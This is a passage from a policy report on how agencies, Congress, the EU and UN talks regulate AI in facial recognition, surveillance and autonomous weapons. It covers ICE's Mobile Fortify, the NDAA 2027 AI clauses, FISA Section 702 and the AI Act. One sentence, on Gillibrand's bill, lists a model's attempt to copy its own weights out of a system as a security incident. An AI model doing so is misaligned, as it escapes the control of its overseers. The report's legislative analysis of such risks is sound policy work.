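DHS has also given the technology to local police. Until December 2025, CBP offered a simpler app called Mobile Identify to officers who do immigration work under agreements with ICE. The app displayed instructions either to contact ICE or to let the person go. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to give a facial recognition app to potentially more than a thousand agencies. It was unclear how DHS would train local officers or whether someone could challenge a wrong match.

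The scans may also become easier to combine with other records. Kimery (2026), in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*, reported in October that ICE had 12 AI applications in use and was linking its divisions' data.

### What lawsuits and letters have produced

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its enforcement tactics, including its use of the app, and Minnesota officials filed a parallel case, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. Legal observers in Maine also sued in February. One alleges that an agent filming her said "we have a nice little database" and told her she was now considered a domestic terrorist.

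EPIC's case is the most relevant to agency guidance because it challenges the withdrawal itself. EPIC argues that DHS acted arbitrarily by dropping the directive and the 2016 app policy without acknowledging or explaining the change. It cites the Supreme Court's 2020 decision that stopped the first Trump administration from ending protections for immigrants who had arrived as children, because officials had not properly reasoned through the decision.

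That precedent helps EPIC, but the immigrants in that case stood to lose work permits and protection from deportation, whereas the directive mostly instructed DHS staff. A court might decide that withdrawing it took nothing from anyone. Even if EPIC wins, DHS could probably withdraw the directive again with a better explanation.

The group may do better under the Privacy Act of 1974. It generally forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless the records fall within an authorized law enforcement activity. Unlike the directive, the Act is a statute, so DHS can't archive it. The dispute will probably be about the law enforcement exception, since ICE says some observers obstruct its officers.

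Members of Congress have gotten few answers. Nine Democratic senators asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using the app, and some wrote again in November after getting no response. In April 2026, ICE's acting director told Representative Maxwell Frost that officers collect "essential biographic and biometric information" about people they deal with, even if they don't arrest them. That admission is now evidence in EPIC's lawsuit. House Democrats have drafted a bill that would require department-wide standards for the apps.

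The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline of the app lists no court order against it through June 2026. It is unclear whether any court has restricted the app since then.

### The White House memos

DHS also has to follow guidance on how agencies use AI from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. The Biden administration's March 2024 memo had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*). On April 3, 2025, the office's new director, Vought (2025), replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which tells agencies to adopt AI faster and merges the two categories into "high-impact" AI.

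An AI system counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. The memo presumes that this covers biometric identification by law enforcement and searches for unknown people in public places. Mobile Fortify does both. For such systems, an agency must:

- test the system before using it
- assess its likely effects, and have someone in the agency who did not develop it review the assessment
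- monitor it for harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- give users and the public a way to send feedback, where appropriate

Agencies had 365 days to comply or stop using the system. These are good rules, and a properly tested Mobile Fortify with a working appeal process would be much less worrying. But an agency can avoid them in several ways. An official can determine in writing that a listed use is not high-impact. Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though an app that officers have used 100,000 times would be hard to call a pilot.

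The chief AI officer can also waive any of the duties if meeting them would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, renew it every year and normally publish a summary. The Pentagon discloses less about waivers of its autonomous weapons reviews.

Two of the memo's exclusions matter most for military AI and surveillance. First, the memo does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, which by statute means roughly a system for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks was therefore outside these rules from the start. For weapons, the memo refers to Directive 3000.09. Second, the intelligence agencies are exempt from the duties for high-impact AI, although the memo encourages them to comply.

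### Did agencies meet the April 2026 deadline?

FedScoop contacted 28 federal agencies and describes the responses it received in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported compliance for 90 high-impact uses and moved four others out of use |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short |
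| NASA | Claimed compliance, but had not finished its monitoring rules or an independent review |
| State | Retired one use; listed no appeal process for its other two |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system; another did not yet meet every requirement |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated public inventory |

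The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so reclassifying them may have been sensible. The missing updates from DHS and Justice are more troubling, because those departments use AI in law enforcement. DHS had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year. FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at the Energy Department, and agencies have little reason to request one if they can miss the deadline without consequences.

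### What Detroit agreed to

In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for allegedly stealing watches. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to an image of the suspect. The city had no policy on the technology at the time, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. It settled his lawsuit in June 2024 and accepted written limits on its police. It also paid him $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024).

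The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the full policy. Police may search only with still images, and only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. Shoplifting is not on the list, so police could not now run the search that led them to Williams. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve any lead. Officers may not use facial recognition on mobile devices, and they may not use it to watch the public or assess immigration status. These limits rule out using an app like Mobile Fortify.

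Police also can't arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed by a photo lineup. The software finds people who look like the suspect, so a witness may pick one of them from a lineup because of that resemblance. The lineup seems to confirm the match but adds almost no independent evidence. Detroit's officers now need other reliable evidence before they can hold the lineup.

The city had 180 days to audit arrests since 2017 that followed facial recognition leads, and had to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. For four years, until June 2028, the city may not weaken the policy, and either side can ask the judge to enforce the agreement.

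It is unclear what the audit found or whether the policy has prevented wrongful arrests. The clearest effect is that a department that had no rules now has detailed written ones. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) notes that Williams and his lawyers got some but not all of what they wanted.

### Expertise, speed and silent repeal

DHS wrote its directive without waiting for Congress. It knew what to require because its staff had run facial recognition systems at airports for years and could test them on different groups of people. Detroit's rules came only after a wrongful arrest and about four years of argument, and they protect people in just one city.

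Expertise is a weaker argument for leaving the rules to agencies than it seems. Detroit's policy, which lawyers, students and a police department wrote in a settlement, is at least as technical as the DHS directive. It requires examiners to record the quality of the image, any enhancements they made and the age of the matching photo.

Agencies can also revise guidance quickly as the technology changes, and a new president should be able to reverse a predecessor's policies. Voters who wanted tougher immigration enforcement did not vote to keep the Biden administration's directive. But none of this justifies withdrawing the directive quietly. Publishing a notice with reasons would have taken DHS very little effort and let Congress and the public respond before officers started scanning faces.

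Guidance sometimes survives an election. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the 2025 memo kept much of the 2024 memo's risk management. I suspect those rules lasted because they hadn't yet stopped anything the new administration badly wanted, while the directive stood in the way of a deportation campaign. If so, such guidance is poor protection from surveillance, because people need it most when the government wants to break it.

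### The five questions for agency guidance

DHS officials wrote the directive, and the Senate-confirmed director of the budget office signed the memo. No one voted on either text. In Detroit, lawyers for the two sides negotiated the limits, and a partly elected civilian police board approved the policy.

Anyone could read the directive until DHS removed it. Much of what the public knows about Mobile Fortify came from leaks and records requests, but the yearly inventory of AI uses that Congress requires revealed in January 2026 that the app's vendor was the Japanese company NEC, according to the *Mobile Fortify* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Detroit's police must send their civilian board a weekly report on facial recognition searches, including any confirmed violations.

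The memo creates no rights for the public, so the budget office has to enforce it against other parts of the same administration. Someone detained for a day because of a false match could not sue under it. In Detroit, Williams can go back to the judge, and an officer who breaks the policy faces dismissal. Anyone else the police wrongly arrest would need to bring a new case, though the written policy would make it easier to show what the officers did wrong.

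The DHS directive lasted 17 months, then disappeared within days. The budget office replaced its memo after about a year. A 2020 statute required the office to issue such guidance, so it can't abandon the subject, but it can rewrite most of the contents.

The directive covered every part of DHS, and the memo covers almost the whole executive branch apart from intelligence and national security systems. Detroit's settlement binds only the city's police, so an ICE officer at the same scene could still scan a person's face with a phone.

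## Congress, the 2027 defense bill and the surveillance law that expires

Congress can replace almost any of the interim rules in the earlier cases. It could write Directive 3000.09 into law, forbid a use of AI that a contract allows, or stop agencies from buying location data. In 2026 it came closer than before to legislating on military AI, through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, but it did not appear to have finished the bill as of December 5.

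By comparison, the surveillance law Section 702 of FISA has an expiry date, so Congress has to revisit it.

### What Congress had enacted before 2026

Four provisions in three defense acts deal directly with autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear decisions.

| Defense act | Section | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 251 | The defense secretary must tell the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 |
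| Fiscal 2025 | 1066 | Yearly report to those committees, through 2029, on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons |
| Fiscal 2025 | 1638 | Policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out a president's nuclear decisions |
| Fiscal 2026 | 1061 | Notice to the committees within 30 days when the Pentagon waives the directive's senior review |

None of these sections limits what the Pentagon may build or use. The department could approve any autonomous weapon and still comply with every section by reporting it on time. The notice about waivers also depends on the directive, because there would be nothing to waive if the Pentagon canceled its senior review.

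In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress also told the Pentagon to write more of its own rules. LawAI, a legal research group, highlights two requirements. Senior officials must form a committee to make policy on advanced AI, and the department must develop a standard way to assess the models it uses.

The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would repeal reporting requirements in more than 40 older provisions, some dating from the fiscal 2016 act. Most of these requirements are probably obsolete, but Congress can easily repeal a useful one along with them if no member defends it.

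### The Senate committee's text, clause by clause

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense bill on June 10, 2026. Fifteen consecutive sections deal mostly with AI. Several aim to speed up its use, including Section 1641, on using AI agents "at scale and speed". The limits are mainly in Section 1647, on autonomous weapons and AI purchasing, and Section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force.

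The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's language largely follows a bill by Democratic Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. The language also takes substantial portions from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, both Democrats. The Republican majority accepted the language into the committee's base text.

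| Clause | Already in Directive 3000.09? | What the committee adds |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Yes, in the same words ("appropriate levels") | The force of a statute, and a duty to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Supervision and termination | Partly: a weapon that can't stay within its limits must stop or ask for input | Systems must allow human supervision and intervention, with a fail-safe for manual control |
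| Target records | Partly: staff must be able to audit the technology | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Testing | Yes, in detail | A statutory duty on the operational test office to ensure that systems work |
| Incident repository | No | A store of data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
| Nuclear launch | No, other Pentagon policy covers it | A ban on using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |

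The supervision clause could have the largest effect. If it requires a working link until impact, it would rule out Horowitz's example of a missile fired where jamming has cut off communications. If it only requires that an operator be able to intervene while a link exists, it would change little.

Target records would help investigators after a bad strike. The Pentagon might at least have learned from a log whether its forces had used Claude in the airstrike on the Iranian schoolchildren, which Amodei did not know. Recording the "logic" will be hard because nobody can fully inspect how a large neural network reaches its output, but the services could record the software's inputs, recommendations and confidence levels.

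The incident repository would let the services learn from one another's near misses, as airlines do. Its value to the public depends on who may read it, and much of it would probably be classified.

The testing clause gives a large duty to an office that is shrinking. Without enough staff, the office could end up meeting the duty only on paper, though having it in law would give the director a stronger case for more funding.

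Members of both parties had sought the ban on AI launch decisions since 2023. It covers the decision to launch but not the advice that leads to it, so it would not apply to a software-generated warning, even though a president might have only minutes to respond.

### The fine print of the Coons-Reed bill

Coons and Reed introduced their bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, on June 8. Its text shows in detail what the committee worked from, though the committee may have changed some clauses. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with human oversight. It is stricter than the directive in some places and clearly looser in others.

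The bill tries to define "appropriate" human judgment, which the directive does not do. It creates two levels, one for weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail and one for weapons that pose moderate or high risk. But it does not state how much human judgment either level requires, or whether a person has to approve each target.

The review would start earlier than the directive's but involve fewer people. The directive requires three approvers at each stage. The under secretary for research and engineering, a post Emil Michael held during the Anthropic dispute, would instead do the review alone before prototyping and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The under secretary for policy, whose office has handled most of the arguments about human judgment, would lose a formal vote.

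Approvals would expire after three years, which is an improvement because a weapon approved today might run very different software by 2029. Weapons that the Pentagon had exempted under the directive would also need a review unless one of the bill's own exceptions applied.

One of those exceptions covers a weapon that nobody continuously monitors. The secretary would have to find, after a review, that it is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and then notify the defense committees. He could go ahead if none of them objected within 30 days. This is the closest the bill comes to giving Congress a say over a particular weapon. The committee veto may be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't block executive action without passing a law. Presidents since then have often treated committee vetoes as advice.

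The directive's waiver leaves the duty to do legal reviews in place, but the bill lets the under secretary waive the updated legal review before fielding, for "compelling national interest" among other reasons. The bill also sets no limit on how long the waiver can last. Legal review checks whether a weapon complies with the law of war, so it seems the worst check to make optional.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers software that suggests targets to a person. Its review applies to weapons and to any "artificial intelligence capability", which would seem to include a language model used for targeting. But it exempts autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could cite that exception to keep a targeting assistant out of the review.

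### The ban on domestic surveillance

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the Senate draft to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The bill's three prohibitions cover the subjects of both of Anthropic's limits, but its weapons ban is much weaker than Anthropic's. It bars autonomous weapons from using lethal force only when they lack appropriate levels of human judgment, and the directive already requires those levels.

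The surveillance ban in the Coons-Reed version looks strong at first. Without a warrant based on probable cause, the Pentagon may not use AI for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" people reasonably believed to be in the United States. It also may not use AI to collect, search or analyze information about them in ways the Constitution forbids. Both restrictions seem to apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", which would close the gap for purchased records.

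The clause ends with an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys a year of location records for 10,000 phones in one city and has a model write a profile of each owner. The agency has no warrant, so the ban seems to apply. But no statute forbids the purchase, and its lawyers could argue that it was lawful, so the exception covers the analysis.

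A judge might reject that argument because it would leave the ban with almost no effect, and might read the exception as covering only activities that a statute such as FISA authorizes. That would be the better reading. But a case might never reach a judge, because people in the file would not know they were in it. Congress could fix the problem by naming the statutes it means.

The Arms Control Association considers the committee's surveillance protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. The ban also applies only to the defense secretary, so it would cover the National Security Agency but not the FBI or ICE.

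### The rival bills

Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, is mainly about responsibility for the use of force, and the committee's text includes its central phrase. Under that phrase, an officer can't blame the software after something goes wrong. But it does not settle what the officer must do beforehand, so an officer could take responsibility for strikes without having examined any of them.

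The *HALO Act* (2026), a bill by Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, would widen the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself. A weapon that does only one of the three would qualify. That would probably include the semi-autonomous loitering munition that waits for a soldier to choose a tank on a screen. The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* describes what appears to be the same bill as also covering AI that recommends or prioritizes targets. The Pentagon would have to name an accountable commander for each engagement involving such systems.

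Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, introduced a bill on June 2 that would ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons and in deciding to launch them. Her Senate bill (2026) also deals with the companies, which the directive doesn't. It defines a covered contract to include training, hosting and integrating an AI model for the Pentagon. Its list of incidents includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and attempts by a model to copy its own weights out of a system. None of the other proposals seems to treat the model itself as a possible security threat.

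The Arms Control Association lists a separate proposal by Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, among the Democratic bills on autonomous weapons and military AI.

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the main House proposal, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, on July 16 with the Michigan Republican Tom Barrett and two other Democrats. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. The "or" means a commander could satisfy the requirement with oversight alone and never approve a strike.

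Beyer's other requirement is much more demanding. For five years, commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, except in missile defense. The thousand attacks that Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate on the first day of the Iran war averaged one every 86 seconds. If AI had generated all of those targets, the military would have needed a great many analysts under this rule or would have had to strike more slowly. Supporters would probably welcome slower strikes, and the Pentagon would resist them.

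This requirement is the most relevant to how the military uses AI now. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the Washington advocacy group ARI, argues that fully autonomous weapons are not new and that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of military work. Most of the Senate committee's text is about weapons, so it would do less to address that problem.

### Where the 2027 bill stands

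Fights over largely unrelated issues have held up the autonomous weapons rules. In mid-July, Senate Democrats blocked the committee's bill from reaching the floor because of Trump's war in Iran. The vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. On July 22, the House passed its own version, H.R. 8800, by 216 to 212.

*House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that the House also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter ID requirements nationwide. Trump had said he would not sign other legislation until Congress sent him that act, but Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes for it.

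It is less clear what H.R. 8800 would do about human judgment. The House subcommittee that handles technology focused on testing capacity, and the House Armed Services Committee published its proposals for a central record of test facilities and regional test hubs. Those would help if the Senate's testing duties became law. Beyer introduced his bill after the committee released its draft, so it was not part of the original text. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) interprets both chambers' bills as attempts to limit the Pentagon's power over policy.

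The watchdog group POGO (2026) wrote on September 18 that House and Senate negotiators might work from the Senate committee's draft without a full Senate vote on it. Congress has finished several recent defense acts this way. Senators outside the committee may therefore have no chance to amend the AI clauses before an up-or-down vote on the whole package.

The House bill and the Senate committee's version were still separate on October 15, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared them in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Lawmakers were still arguing in mid-November. No compromise text appeared to be public as of early December, so people outside the negotiations cannot yet tell which AI clauses have survived.

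If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill dies along with the separate proposals from Kelly, Schiff, Gillibrand, Slotkin and Beyer. The Pentagon would still get its money, because Congress provides it in a separate appropriations bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary puts that funding at nearly $1.1 trillion. The department therefore has less to lose if the bill fails than supporters of the AI clauses do.

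Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January. They could accept the committee's text now or wait and seek one closer to Schiff's or Beyer's in 2027. If they wait, Trump could veto a stronger bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Congress overrode his December 2020 veto of the defense act, but that act had broad Republican support, and a bill built around Democratic limits on AI weapons might not.

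The new majority could also use committee hearings or conditions in appropriations bills. Coons is the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill, which gives him a second way to advance his proposals.

### The surveillance law with an expiry date

Section 702, enacted in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. A special court approves only the program's general rules, once a year.

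The government also collects messages that Americans send to a target. FBI agents can then search the collection for an American's name, again without a warrant. In 2023 the government released a court opinion showing that agents had improperly searched for people involved in the 2020 racial justice protests and the January 6 Capitol riot.

Critics have had some leverage each time the law has neared expiry, because the intelligence agencies badly want to keep it. In the 2024 renewal, Congress wrote into statute several changes that the FBI had already made to its own procedures, including a requirement that a supervisor or lawyer give approval before agents search for an American. Because the FBI had tried these interim rules first, legislators had some evidence that agents could work with them.

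Reformers wanted more, but in April 2024 a House proposal to require a warrant for those searches failed on a 212 to 212 tie. Days later the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. Reformers did get a short renewal, with a new expiry date of April 20, 2026.

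Congress postponed the authority's April expiration, and by June the deadline was June 12. Early on June 5, a Senate vote to advance an extension failed when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On June 11, the House failed to pass a short-term extension and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

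The argument went beyond privacy. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) described an uproar over Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, his housing finance regulator, as acting intelligence chief. That choice gave members who might have accepted the program under another official a reason to vote no.

DiMolfetta (2026) wrote on June 12, in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, that Section 702 was about to expire for the first time. It is unclear when or on what terms Congress has since restored it. CBS News (2026) noted in *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* that people disagreed about what a lapse would mean. The surveillance court's yearly approvals can outlast the statute, so collection might continue for months, though companies might challenge the government's orders.

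Neither the warrant requirement nor the Government Surveillance Reform Act's limits on buying data had become law when the deadline arrived. An expiry date ensures that Congress will return to a subject, but in 2026 the result was postponements and failed votes instead of new limits.

AI gives Congress another reason to revisit the law. FISA defines a "query" as using one or more terms to retrieve Americans' communications, which fits someone typing a name into a search box. If an analyst instead asks a language model to summarize everything in a foreign target's mailbox, the summary might describe what a dozen Americans wrote, although the analyst never searched for any of them. The rules on queries probably would not apply.

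### Codify now, or wait for something better?

The best reason to enact the Senate text now is that the directive is easy to change, and Trump has already ordered a rewrite. A statute would stop a deputy secretary from ending the reviews with a signature. It would also create records and incident data that no current statute requires, and a later Congress could use them to write better rules.

But a weak statute can be worse than none. Courts give a president the most room when he acts with Congress's approval, an idea from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case. Critics of a new autonomous weapon can now argue that Congress has never authorized it. If the law included the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon could answer that Congress had considered the question and let the department decide the level. Similarly, if the surveillance clause's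 exception covers any lawful purchase, Congress might appear to have endorsed AI analysis of purchased data.

The instruction to "maximize" autonomy deserves more attention than it has received. It would bind a future defense secretary who wanted to go slower.

Senator Rounds's worry that new rules will soon be outdated is a weaker objection to the NDAA than to most legislation, because Congress passes an NDAA every year. Senate Bill 4784 has two sections of technical corrections to the fiscal 2026 act. Congress could fix a bad definition of autonomy within a year or two if enough members noticed it.

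Expiry dates could reduce the risk further, but Congress should put them only on exceptions and waivers and keep protections permanent. Section 702's expiry date puts pressure on the government because it loses a power if Congress does nothing. Beyer's rule is a protection that would lapse after five years unless Congress acted. Commanders could then stop checking AI-generated targets, so the Pentagon would only have to wait.

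On balance, the records, the incident repository, the three-year limit on approvals and the nuclear ban are worth enacting now. They are specific enough that an inspector could tell whether the Pentagon had complied. The surveillance clause should wait unless negotiators narrow its exception.

### The five questions for Congress

Elected legislators write statutes, whereas elected officials wrote at most part of any earlier interim rule. But a committee wrote the Senate's AI clauses, and the full Senate may never debate them separately, which makes the process less democratic than elections alone would suggest.

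The bills and statutes are public, but breaches are harder to see. The Pentagon's reports on autonomous weapons go to the defense committees and may be classified, while the government publishes yearly figures on Section 702 and has declassified some of the surveillance court's opinions.

Congress can enforce a statute by cutting funding or calling officials to testify, but the Coons-Reed bill has no penalties and gives no one a right to sue. People whose messages the government may have collected also have trouble suing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists could not sue because they had not shown that Section 702 surveillance of them was certainly impending.

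Congress can change a statute by passing a new one, and the NDAA provides an opportunity every year. Section 702 is the only rule in these cases that expires if Congress does nothing.

The Senate text would cover the Pentagon but not the CIA, the FBI, immigration agents or local police. Section 702 covers messages collected from companies when the target is a foreigner abroad. Neither would stop ICE from buying an American's location history and using a language model to analyze it.

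## The EU AI Act and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Congress has legislated on military AI piecemeal. Two alternatives are a general AI law, like the one the European Union passed in 2024, and a treaty, which governments have discussed for autonomous weapons since 2014. Neither has closed the gap in military AI rules so far. The EU's law excludes military and national security uses, and a UN conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 without a commitment to binding rules.

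### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices and puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI, such as software that helps police assess evidence. It binds public authorities as well as companies. But Article 2(3) excludes any AI system supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it also covers a private contractor working for an army.

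According to its preamble, the Act excludes national security because the EU treaties leave it to the member states. It excludes military AI because that falls under public international law, which the preamble calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force. International law has no specific rules on autonomous weapons, so the EU in effect left the subject to the UN talks in Geneva.

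The preamble also covers systems used by both soldiers and police. An example would be software that finds and follows people in drone video.

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells it only to armies | No |
| The company sells it to armies and to border police | Yes, the product must comply, but the army's own use stays exempt |
| An army lends its copy to police for a football match | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |
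| An army buys a version made for police | Not for the army's use |

These rules make sense for armies, whose purposes are usually obvious. They are harder to apply to a domestic intelligence service that shares a database with the police, because the government decides first whether a search was for national security or law enforcement. Courts may not always accept its decision. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that governments ordering phone companies to hand over customers' data could not escape EU privacy law just by citing national security.

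Other law still covers the excluded uses. Armies must follow the law of armed conflict, and intelligence services must follow national statutes and the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required independent approval before a state intercepts messages in bulk, and oversight throughout. The court also lets people challenge secret surveillance without proving that they were subject to it, at least where national remedies are weak. The US Supreme Court rejected the challenge by the lawyers and journalists in *Clapper* for lack of such proof. Europeans therefore have better protection from AI surveillance by intelligence services than the AI Act alone suggests, though none of these rules sets standards for the AI itself.

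### Police and live facial recognition

Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which mostly means cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist. They may use it only where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
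- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, including murder and rape, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused. They cannot make a decision that harms someone based solely on a match. The US Department of Homeland Security had this protection in its 2023 directive but then withdrew it.

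The exceptions apply only in countries that pass a national law allowing them, so police can't use live recognition where parliament hasn't acted. In the United States, by contrast, an agency can generally go ahead until a legislature stops it.

The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, which leaves a large gap. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, a change aimed at Pride marches. Attending a banned assembly is a petty offense, so scanning the crowd live would breach the Act. But police who film a march and search the video the next day can argue that this isn't real-time use.

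The Act has weaker rules for recorded footage. Police generally need approval within 48 hours and may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime. But those rules are among the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed those duties until December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing, border control and biometrics, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Supporters argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready.

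That is a fair reason to give a small manufacturer more time, but a poor one for the police, who don't need a technical standard to ask a judge for permission. The delay also postpones the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, though governments can exempt police and border officers from that rule. The delay did not affect the ban on live biometric identification, but it shows that legislative lag can continue for years after a statute passes.

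### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the parties held three expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then moved the work to a Group of Governmental Experts open to every party. They set up the group in 2016 and have reconvened it yearly under temporary mandates.

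The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, including how long to meet. In 2022 Russia insisted on only 10 days of meetings for the following year, when many others wanted 20. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2022), the final report of the 2022 talks did little more than list the types of proposals discussed.

In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Everyone could agree to this wording because Austria could still hope for a treaty and the United States for guidelines. Over the next three years the experts spent 30 days of formal meetings on a single draft.

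The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions, but they aren't binding. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. CIVICUS's *Killer robots* reports that the second passed in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and that Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. That resolution set up consultations in New York, which covered ethics and human rights as well as the law of war. A third passed in December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and this time the United States voted against.

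### Banned weapons and regulated weapons

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft as of December 2025, describes lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts even if a person set the parameters for its targets. The draft would therefore cover the loitering munition from the discussion of Directive 3000.09, which is launched toward a square on the map to hit any tank it recognizes.

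The draft has two tiers. It prohibits LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that forces otherwise can't use in compliance with the law of war. It also prohibits using them when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as that law requires. All other LAWS are legal but regulated. States should:

- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
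- make sure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement
- be able to switch it off in time, or build in a way for it to disable itself
- restrict it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

The prohibitions add little, because they cover weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and those are already illegal. Most of what is new is in the measures for regulated weapons, which are worded as recommendations ("should"). Our munition would meet them if its makers limited its search area and flight time and gave it a self-destruct mechanism. The International Committee of the Red Cross went further in its August working paper, asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on the rest (ICRC, 2026).

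The draft got weaker in 2026. On September 3, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained why he had removed a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful LAWS. According to the unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked watering down duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Switzerland warned that any further dilution would put the whole package at risk.

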